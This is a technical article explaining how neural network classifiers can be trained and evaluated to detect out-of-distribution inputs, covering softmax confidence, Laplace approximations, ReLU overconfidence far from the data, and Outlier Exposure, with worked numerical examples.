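# Training neural networks to be confident on familiar inputs and uncertain on outliers

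## Confidence, output variance and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list. It does this for any input of the right format, so a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle also produces ten probabilities for a photograph of a house number or for random noise. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution inputs, or inliers, and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, or outliers. OOD detection is the task of telling them apart, so that a system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person. Models commonly rely on the "closed-set" assumption that inputs in use will follow the training distribution. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues,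 2021), detection is hard because nobody can model every distribution an outlier might come from.

One remedy is to train the network on both inliers and outliers, so that it is confident on inliers and uncertain on outliers. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, proposed minimising the variance of the network's outputs on inliers while maximising it on outliers. They adapted the idea from two methods that act directly on the predicted probabilities: Outlier Exposure, introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), and a method from *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). An ordinary trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so the variance has to be defined using Bayesian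 statistics, building on how a classifier computes its probabilities.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Logits of 4, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the confidence is 93.6%. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 99.7%. Adding 10 to all three has no effect, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The lowest possible confidence is $1/K$, which occurs when all $K$ logits are equal.

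The softmax readily produces high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential, which turns small additions to the logits into large changes in the probabilities. The probabilities must also sum to one, so even when an input belongs to none of the classes, all of its probability is divided among them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on images of plant disease, gives this competition between classes as a reason to try five independent yes-or-no outputs instead of the softmax.

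Standard training does little to hold confidence down. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one training input is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class $y$. This loss approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches one. It is computed only on training inputs, so it does not directly constrain the network's outputs elsewhere. For ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and their input, Hein and colleagues proved that confidence tends to 100% along almost any direction as the input is scaled up without bound.

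### The threshold detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and then fed it random Gaussian noise. Its average confidence was 91% on the noise and 86% on real digits that it misclassified. Anyone who took these numbers as the chance of a correct answer would be badly misled.

Confidence was nevertheless even higher on most real digits. A randomly chosen digit had higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. This difference is enough to build a detector that flags every input whose confidence is at or below a chosen threshold $\delta$ (the form of the rule in *Igeood*, 2022). The method, known as the maximum softmax probability baseline, requires only a trained classifier, with no outliers or further training.

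The baseline does worse on outliers that resemble the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text. Words from the newspaper received higher confidence than words from tweets 80% of the time. For words from weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire, the figure was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network's average confidence on weblog words was 93%. Researchers have since proposed many other scores, including distances between an input's internal features and those of the training data. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) places the softmax baseline at the start of this line of work. The baseline remains the usual reference point, and the plant disease comparison measures its other methods against it.

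### AUROC, FPR95 and mean maximum confidence

Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.60 on five inliers, and 0.95, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 on four outliers. A confidence-based detector gives higher outlier scores to inputs with lower confidence.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random inlier. In the example, the outlier has the lower confidence in sixteen of the twenty outlier-inlier pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The measure does not depend on a threshold.

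FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold is just high enough to catch 95% of the outliers. This definition treats outliers as the positive class, though papers differ on this. With only four outliers, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold must rise to 0.95. Three of the five inliers are then flagged, giving an FPR95 of 60%, and most of these false alarms are due to one confident outlier.

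On real data, a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large rise in FPR95, which is why papers report both. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes results for an older detector, OpenMax, on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. OpenMax's AUROC was 90.5% against MNIST digits and 86.9% against CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred other classes, while its FPR95 rose from 23% to 48%.

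Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a dataset. In the example it is 86% on the inliers and 65% on the outliers. It should be high on inliers and low on outliers, but it can fall on outliers without any improvement in detection. If a change to the network lowered all nine confidences by 0.2, MMC on the outliers would drop to 45%, but the AUROC would stay at 80% because the order of the inputs would be the same. MMC on outliers therefore means little without MMC on inliers.

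### The weight posterior and the Laplace approximation

Training ends with one setting of the network's weights, but many other settings would fit the training data about as well. Bayesian statistics describes how plausible each setting is with a weight posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the training data. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the weights $\theta$ is proportional to the probability of the training labels under $\theta$ times a prior density, which expresses how plausible $\theta$ was before the data were observed.

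Ordinary training already includes both factors. Cross-entropy is the negative log probability of the labels, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, is the negative log of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Their sum, the training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, is therefore the negative log of the posterior, up to a constant, and the trained weights $\theta^*$ are at a peak of the posterior. The exact posterior of a large network cannot be computed, so researchers approximate it.

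The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around that peak. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, derive it from a second-order expansion of the loss at the trained weights. The slope there is zero, which leaves only the curvature:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*), \qquad p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta^*, H^{-1})$$

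Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is centred on the trained weights, and its covariance is the inverse of $H$. A weight has small variance if moving it raises the loss steeply, because the data then constrain it tightly, and large variance if it can move far with little increase in loss.

To make a prediction, one can draw several sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the input through the network with each, and average the resulting probabilities. The method runs after ordinary training, so it works on a network that somebody else trained. The obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Practical versions keep only its diagonal, factor it into smaller matrices layer by layer (the Kronecker-factored approximation), or apply the method to the last layer alone.

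The curvature has a part from the data and a part from the prior. A Gaussian prior adds its precision, the reciprocal of its variance, to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. If the data constrain a weight strongly, with a curvature of 100, lowering the prior precision from 1 to 0.1 leaves the weight's posterior variance at about 0.01. For a weight that the data hardly constrain, with a curvature of 0.01, the same change raises the variance from about 1 to about 9.

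Practitioners usually tune the prior variance after training. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed that, under a standard approximation, a two-class ReLU classifier becomes less confident as the prior variance grows and returns to the ordinary network's confidence as it shrinks to zero. A very large prior variance would fix overconfidence on outliers but would also make the network underconfident on inliers. They therefore picked the value that best combined accurate, confident predictions on held-out inliers with predictions spread evenly across the classes on noise images.

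Their results show this compromise. With the Kronecker-factored version on a CIFAR-10 classifier, MMC fell from 62.5% to 43.0% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, but it also fell from 97.1% to 86.5% on CIFAR-10 itself, and the AUROC dropped from 95.8% to 94.8%. A Laplace approximation to the last layer alone did better, with an AUROC of 96.4%, though it also lowered confidence on the inliers. In their later paper on learnable uncertainty, Kristiadi and colleagues criticize tuning by a single number as inflexible, which motivated their variance method.

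### Two meanings of variance

"The variance of the network's outputs" can mean two different things, and maximising the wrong one on outliers would do harm.

It might mean how unequal the class probabilities are within one prediction. Their average is always $1/K$, so this spread across classes is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(p_c - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The spread is zero when every class has the same probability. It is greatest when one class has all the probability, reaching 0.09 with ten classes. A network trained to maximise the spread on outliers would become confident about them, when the aim is to make it uncertain.

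Output variance, in the sense that Kristiadi and colleagues use, is how much an input's logits vary when one draws the weights from the weight posterior. They compute the variance of each logit over the draws and add up the results for all the classes. Four invented inputs to a two-class network, each with two draws of the weights, show how the quantities relate:

| Logits, first draw | Logits, second draw | Output variance | Confidence after averaging | Spread across classes after averaging |
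|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0 | 98% | 0.23 |
| 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 8 | 50% | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4, 0 | 8, 4 | 8 | 98% | 0.23 |

The top row shows the desired outputs for an inlier, and the row below it shows those for an outlier. In the outlier row, each draw is 98% confident, but the draws favor opposite classes. This high output variance produces low confidence because averaging the draws gives a uniform prediction.

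The other rows show that output variance and confidence are only loosely related. When both draws give equal logits to the two classes, the prediction is uniform with no output variance, so low variance does not by itself make a network confident. In the bottom row, the second draw adds 4 to both logits. Output variance is as high as in the second row, but confidence does not change, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Summing the variance of each logit separately counts such shared shifts in full. Output variance is thus a proxy for uncertainty about the class, and one has to check on real outliers that raising it lowers confidence.

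Disagreement between draws is not always the best signal for detection either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares several scores on CIFAR-10. For scores based on softmax and logits, Bayesian networks did marginally better on average than ordinary ones. Mutual information, which measures only the uncertainty from disagreement between draws, did significantly worse than the other scores. The paper attributes this to the choice of prior, a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent, so the result may be due more to the posterior it produces than to disagreement in general.

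### The two-part loss

Methods that train on both kinds of data minimise a loss of the same general form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[\ell_{\text{in}}\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{training outliers}}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the data, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the outlier term. Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and 1 for text, which had a negligible effect on classification accuracy. Hein and colleagues used 1, with equal numbers of training images and noise images in each batch. Training outliers are the ones used in the loss. Test outliers, used to evaluate the detector, must come from different sources, because the detector is meant to catch outliers that were unavailable during training.

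The methods differ mainly in $\ell_{\text{out}}$. In Outlier Exposure, it is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction, which is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the confidence on a noise image or, in a stronger version, the maximum of that logarithm over a small neighbourhood of the image. Kristiadi and colleagues use the negative output variance, so lowering the loss makes the network's output on the outlier vary more across plausible weights.

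Outlier Exposure and the method of Hein and colleagues change the classifier's weights, so they keep the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled inliers. Kristiadi and colleagues start from a trained classifier and instead use the output variance on inliers as $\ell_{\text{in}}$, with no labels in either term.

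## Checking whether a ReLU network is overconfident far from its training data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of its prediction as one scales up its input. Their proof uses the fact that the network consists of finitely many affine pieces. A simple experiment on a trained network shows how far one must scale an input before the network becomes almost certain.

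### Affine pieces

An affine function is a linear map plus a constant. Each unit in a ReLU network computes an affine function of the previous layer's outputs and then replaces a negative result by zero. The unit is therefore either "on", and passes its result along unchanged, or "off", and outputs zero. If one fixes which units are on, every layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A chain of such steps is again affine, so the logits are

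$$f(x) = V^r x + b^r$$

Here $r$ labels the pattern of on and off units. The matrix $V^r$ has one row per class, and row $v_k^r$ determines how the logit of class $k$ changes with the input.

All inputs with the same pattern make up one region of the input space. Once the pattern in the earlier layers is fixed, whether a unit is on depends on a single linear inequality in $x$. In a network with $N$ hidden units, each region is therefore an intersection of $N$ half-spaces. Such an intersection is a polytope, a convex set with flat sides, and may extend to infinity. There are at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

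The same description applies to convolutional layers, residual and skip connections, and average pooling, which are all linear. It also applies to max pooling and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

A network with one input, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to write out in full:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \quad z_1 = h_2, \quad z_2 = 0.5\,h_1$$

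| Region | Units on | Logit $z_1$ | Logit $z_2$ | Gap $z_1 - z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x \le 0$ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $0 < x \le 1$ | $h_1$ | 0 | $0.5x$ | $-0.5x$ |
| $x > 1$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $x - 1$ | $0.5x$ | $0.5x - 1$ |

The network has three regions, and two of them extend to infinity.

### Why confidence tends to 100%

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues has one condition: in no region does $V^r$ have two identical rows. Under this condition, for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

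$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

In the proof, the points $\alpha x$ trace a ray from the origin through $x$ as $\alpha$ grows. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points of the ray, it also contains every point between them. The ray therefore passes through each region at most once, and because the number of regions is finite, it eventually enters one and stays there.

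In that last region the logits are $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + b_k$, dropping the label $r$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over another class $j$ is

$$g_j(\alpha) = \alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x + (b_{k^*} - b_j)$$

This grows linearly with $\alpha$ unless the two classes tie, with $(v_{k^*} - v_j)\cdot x = 0$. Since the two rows differ, a tie requires $x$ to lie exactly on a particular hyperplane. There are finitely many such hyperplanes, and together they have zero volume, which is why the theorem holds for "almost every" input. For all other inputs, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}(\alpha x)}$ gives a confidence of

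$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k^*} e^{-g_j(\alpha)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the confidence goes to one.

The argument does not depend on the training data, so the result holds for any weights that meet the condition, including those of a network trained to be uncertain on outliers. Such training can change the scale at which confidence becomes high, but it cannot remove the limit.

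Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, and they find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it unless its output is constant. If the condition fails in some region, the conclusion still holds for all rays that don't end there. In the small network above, it fails for negative $x$, where both hidden units are off and both rows of $V$ are zero, so the confidence stays at 50% however far the input moves. The paper left open how to produce this behavior deliberately during training in every region that extends to infinity.

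### Dividing the logits by a temperature

In the positive direction, the small network becomes certain quickly. Scaling the input $x = 1$ by a factor $\alpha$ above 1 gives a logit gap of $0.5\alpha - 1$. A common correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 10$ the results are as follows:

| Scale $\alpha$ | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with $T = 10$ |
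|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.711 |
| 100 | 49 | over 0.9999 | 0.993 |

The temperature divides the slope of the gap by ten, but the gap still grows without bound. With a temperature of 1,000, confidence would still reach 0.993 at a scale of about 9,800. To keep confidence down at every scale, the divisor would have to grow with the input at least as fast as the gap does. Averaging over a weight posterior can have this effect, because the spread of the logits also grows with the scale.

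Temperature scaling can nevertheless improve detection on ordinary images. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) combined it with a small change to each pixel in the direction that raises the network's confidence. Their method, ODIN, relies on the observation that this change tends to raise confidence more on inliers than on outliers. They used temperatures of up to 1,000. ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on cropped images from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. FPR95 here is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers.

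With two classes, temperature cannot change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, because at any given temperature confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. With three or more classes, the order can depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, logits of 5, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 98.7%, slightly more than the 98.2% for logits of 8, 4 and −6. At a temperature of 1,000 the order reverses, because confidence then depends mainly on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits. Such reordering can separate inliers from outliers better when the logits are moderate.

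Far from the training data, ODIN's score tends to 100% at any fixed temperature, so ODIN accepts the input as an inlier. Hein and colleagues add that ODIN changes the pixels in a direction that raises confidence. ODIN's results also depend on some knowledge of the outliers, since Liang and colleagues chose the temperature and the size of the pixel change separately for each outlier dataset, using 1,000 of its images.

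### Radial basis function networks

High confidence far away is not a property of every classifier that uses the softmax. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, the logits are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{n} w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Every bump shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from its centre. Far from all the training inputs, all the logits are close to zero, so the classes have nearly equal probabilities. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives a distance that is sufficient. Let $d$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training input, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{rl} - w_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes $r$ and $k$. Every class probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if

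$$d^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

For example, with ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every probability lies between 9% and 11% once the input is at least 2.64 units from the nearest training input. Doubling $A$ raises this distance only to 2.77, because $A$ appears inside a logarithm.

In this formula, "far" means far from the nearest training input. Theorem 3.1 instead concerns scaling an input along a ray, and it doesn't give the distance at which a ReLU network becomes certain, so one has to measure that distance for a trained network.

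### The scaling test

Hein and colleagues measured it with random noise. The procedure is:

1. Draw a noise image in which every pixel value is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Multiply the whole image by a factor $\alpha$, starting at 1, and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the network's confidence reaches 99.9%.
3. Repeat for many images (they used 10,000) and report the median factor.
4. Project the scaled images back into the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1, and report the share on which confidence exceeds 95%.

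Increasing $\alpha$ gradually in step 2 is safer than searching by halving an interval, because confidence can fall before it rises. For example, the small network is 62% confident in its second class at $\alpha = 1$, 50% confident at $\alpha = 2$, and 99.9% confident in its first class at about $\alpha = 15.8$. Code that clips pixel values before they reach the network must be off until step 4. Standardising the pixels with a fixed mean and standard deviation is fine, because it only adds an affine layer.

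One can also compare the gap between the top two logits at two very large scales. In the small network, the gap is 499 at a scale of 1,000 and 999 at a scale of 2,000, so it roughly doubles, as expected from the proof. If the gap levels off instead, some layer is limiting the logits.

Hein and colleagues ran the test on normally trained networks and on networks trained with their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). ACET searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident and trains the network to be less confident there.

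| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, normal training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | $3.0 \times 10^{15}$ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Over 95% confident after projection, normal training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Over 95% confident after projection, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

As the theorem predicts, scaling up the noise produced high confidence in all eight networks. Normally trained networks needed only small scaling factors, and on MNIST a factor of 1.5 was typically enough. ACET raised the required factor enormously on MNIST and moderately on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but did not change the median on CIFAR-100.

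The projected images differ greatly from the original noise. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values exceed 1, so projection sets most of the image to maximum brightness. At the factor for the MNIST network trained with ACET, the projected image is almost certainly blank white. If each network's images were scaled by that network's own factors, as the paper's description implies, the two training methods were tested on different images for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

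CIFAR-100 offers the fairest comparison, because both networks had the same median factor. After projection, the normally trained network was overconfident on 99.8% of the images and the ACET network on none. ACET therefore changed the network's behaviour within the image range without changing the typical scale at which it became certain outside that range. The projected result is more relevant for users who need low confidence on valid images, and the factor is more relevant when inputs have no upper limit.

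Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, used a fixed scale and measured detection instead of the factor. In one version of the test, they multiplied uniform noise by 10,000. In the other, they moved each noise image 10,000 units in a random direction, which can make pixel values negative as well as large. The proof also covers this case, because a straight line through finitely many convex regions must eventually stay in one of them.

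They also count inliers as positive, so a detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%. Normally trained networks did worse than that in every test, with values from 99.4% to 100% on five datasets, because they gave far-away noise higher confidence than many real inliers. Outlier Exposure did little better, with an FPR95 of 57% for scaled noise on MNIST and at least 85% in all the other tests. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds regardless of how the weights were obtained.

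### Other activations and normalisation

Many current networks, including most transformers, use smooth activations such as GELU, so they are not piecewise affine and the theorem does not directly apply. A GELU unit multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Like the ReLU, it returns roughly the input itself when the input is large and positive, and roughly zero when the input is large and negative.

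In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested whether the outputs of GELU networks also grow without bound. They trained a network with 64 GELU units to reproduce $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, then evaluated it at 200 and −200. The outputs were about 1,100 and 1,180, far below the correct 40,000 but consistent with linear growth on both sides. Units with positive input weights caused the growth on the right, and those with negative input weights caused it on the left. Of 15 more networks of different widths, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides. The output of a similar network of sigmoid units, which have an upper limit on their outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

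These networks have one input and predict a number instead of a class. A classifier would become highly confident far from its training data only if the logits of different classes grew at different rates. That seems likely for GELU because it closely resembles ReLU for large inputs, and the scaling test would show whether this happens in a particular network.

Normalisation layers matter more than the choice between ReLU and GELU. Layer normalisation rescales each input's activations separately, which keeps them within fixed limits. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits computed from them then stay bounded too, so confidence cannot tend to 100%. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent overconfidence in this way, because it limits the logits only on the training set.

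Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, found that small ReLU networks trained on curves with one input continued the trend at the edge of the training data, but that adding a single layer normalisation layer made their outputs soon level off. A network with layer normalisation can still fail the scaling test, because bounded logits can still produce high confidence. For example, if the gap between a two-class network's logits levels off at 10, its confidence is over 99.99%.

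### Ordinary images are bounded

Theorem 3.1 assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. An image whose brightest pixel is at 1 cannot be scaled up without leaving this range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. It does not by itself explain why a CIFAR-10 classifier is confident about a photograph of a house number.

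*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) argues that intuitions from scaling inputs are misleading for images. With two input dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to move far out along a ray. Image outliers are usually pictures of something else at normal brightness, and it is debatable whether a digit with magnified pixel values should even count as an outlier. The paper also reports that softmax confidence detects outliers on common image benchmarks with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, well above the 50% expected by chance.

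Their explanation is that a deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to contain few of these features, or to combine them in unusual ways, so the activations in the last hidden layer are smaller or fit no class well. Smaller activations produce smaller logit gaps and lower confidence, whereas scaling up an image increases both.

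To test this, they trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels and gave it about 100 million random images in the same format. The images it classified most confidently were noisy but contained recognisable features of digits. At least in this small case, high confidence within the bounded range was linked to resemblance to the training data.

Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much of the detection error comes from extrapolation by the softmax. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each of five datasets and used the other four as outliers. A score based on the softmax probabilities had an average AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 92.6% for a score based on the density of the training data around an input's last-layer activations. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to outliers that the softmax places in regions of high confidence and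 to training images that are ambiguous between classes. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to outliers whose activations overlap with those of inliers, which no score computed from those activations could separate.

The split depends on the accuracy of the density estimate, since any error in it counts as overlap. The split also varied between datasets. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the softmax accounted for 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5, while for CIFAR-100 the softmax accounted for 2.0 and overlap for 17.5. Extrapolation therefore causes error on bounded images, but less than overlap does on average, and removing high confidence far from the data would not change the overlap.

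Other evidence suggests that confidence falls on unfamiliar images. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues, who found on eight datasets that predictions tend towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss. For a classifier with equally common classes, it is the uniform distribution. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with unbounded growth partly by noting that softmax probabilities cannot diverge, but this does not weaken Theorem 3.1, because the logits can still diverge and push the probabilities to 0 and 1. The better explanation is that Kang and colleagues replaced familiar data with less familiar data, while the theorem concerns magnifying a fixed input.

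Magnified inputs occur in some applications. Ziomek and colleagues describe a robot arm controlled from camera images, where the pixels may be brighter than any in the training set. Measurements without a natural upper limit, such as sensor readings or sums of money, can also exceed the values seen in training. The scaling test measures a risk that can arise in these applications. If images have a fixed range of pixel values, detection has to be tested on unfamiliar images within that range.

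## Lowering confidence on collected outliers with Outlier Exposure

Unfamiliar images within the normal range of pixel values are easy to collect, because almost any photograph that shows none of the training classes qualifies. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on such images. Hendrycks and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2019. They expected that a network trained to be uncertain on one large, varied set of outliers would also be uncertain on outliers from other sources.

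### The procedure

The method minimises a two-part loss in which the uniform distribution is the target for outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{inliers}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{training outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x)\Big]$$

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the method as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the inliers in the usual way. For CIFAR-10 this took 100 epochs, or passes over the training set, with a learning rate that started at 0.1.
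2. Collect a large set of outliers, and remove any that also appear among the inliers or the test outliers.
3. Continue training the whole network on batches of both kinds, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and $\lambda = 1$ for text. The learning rate for CIFAR-10 now starts at 0.001.
4. Stop after 10 epochs for most image classifiers or 2 epochs for text classifiers. An epoch here is one pass over the inliers, so the network need not see every outlier.
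5. Flag new inputs whose confidence is below a threshold, as with the softmax baseline.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" chooses $\lambda$ without using the test outliers. It uses separate validation outliers, including uniform noise, averages of two training images, and training images with their patches shuffled or their colours inverted.

A classifier can also be trained with the outliers from the first epoch instead of being fine-tuned on them later. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with outliers raised the classification error from 5.16% to 5.27% and lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5%. Training from scratch with outliers gave an error of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues still used fine-tuning in their main experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory. Judging by these results, including the outliers from the start is the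 better choice when a new classifier has to be trained anyway.

### The outlier term for one prediction

Suppose a network with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others. The outlier term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\log 0.91 + 9\log 0.01\right) = 4.15$$

The term's lowest possible value is $\log 10 = 2.30$, which occurs when every class has a probability of 0.1. An average near 2.30 during training therefore means that the network's predictions on the training outliers have become almost uniform.

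Nearly all of the 4.15 comes from the nine small probabilities. The derivative of the term with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - 1/K$, which is 0.81 for the top class and −0.09 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the top logit and raises the rest. The derivative for the top class approaches 0.9 as confidence approaches 100%, so the correction does not shrink for the most overconfident predictions.

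### The optimal output

The two terms conflict wherever inliers and outliers look alike. To find the best compromise, let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of the inliers and the training outliers at an input $x$, and let $\pi_c(x)$ be the true probability of class $c$ for an inlier at $x$. The input then contributes the following to the expected loss:

$$-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,\pi_c(x) + \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log p_c(x)$$

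This has the form of a cross-entropy, with the bracketed weights as the target. A cross-entropy is smallest when the output is proportional to its target. Dividing the weights by their sum, $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, gives the optimal output:

$$p_c^*(x) = w(x)\,\pi_c(x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

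It is a mixture of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ten classes and a true probability of 0.95 for the top class, the optimal confidence depends on the densities as follows:

| Inlier density relative to outlier density | $w$ | Optimal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| Twice as high | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.67 |
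| 10 times lower | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 100 times lower | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as doubling the outlier density. The uniform part adds the same amount to every class, so the top class stays the same wherever inliers occur, and in principle the method does not reduce accuracy on inliers.

If neither dataset has any density at $x$, the numerator and denominator of $w(x)$ are both zero. The input contributes nothing to the loss, so the loss doesn't determine the network's output there. The output depends on how the network extrapolates, and far from the data a ReLU network extrapolates with confidence near 100%. This is why Outlier Exposure helped so little on noise that Rashid and colleagues had multiplied by 10,000.

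The derivation agrees with a theorem in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022). They call $w(x)$ the probability that $x$ is an inlier, and they interpret $\lambda$ as the ratio of outliers to inliers among the inputs. Because this probability is defined only where at least one of the densities is positive, they recommend using training outliers that can occur anywhere in the input range. They also stress that the result describes an ideal classifier. A real network is trained on finitely many examples and may never reach the optimum, though it may also generalise usefully to inputs where the loss does not constrain its output.

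### Ambiguous inliers

The formula also shows a weakness in using confidence as the detection score. The optimal confidence equals

$$\frac{1}{K} + w(x)\Big(\max_c \pi_c(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

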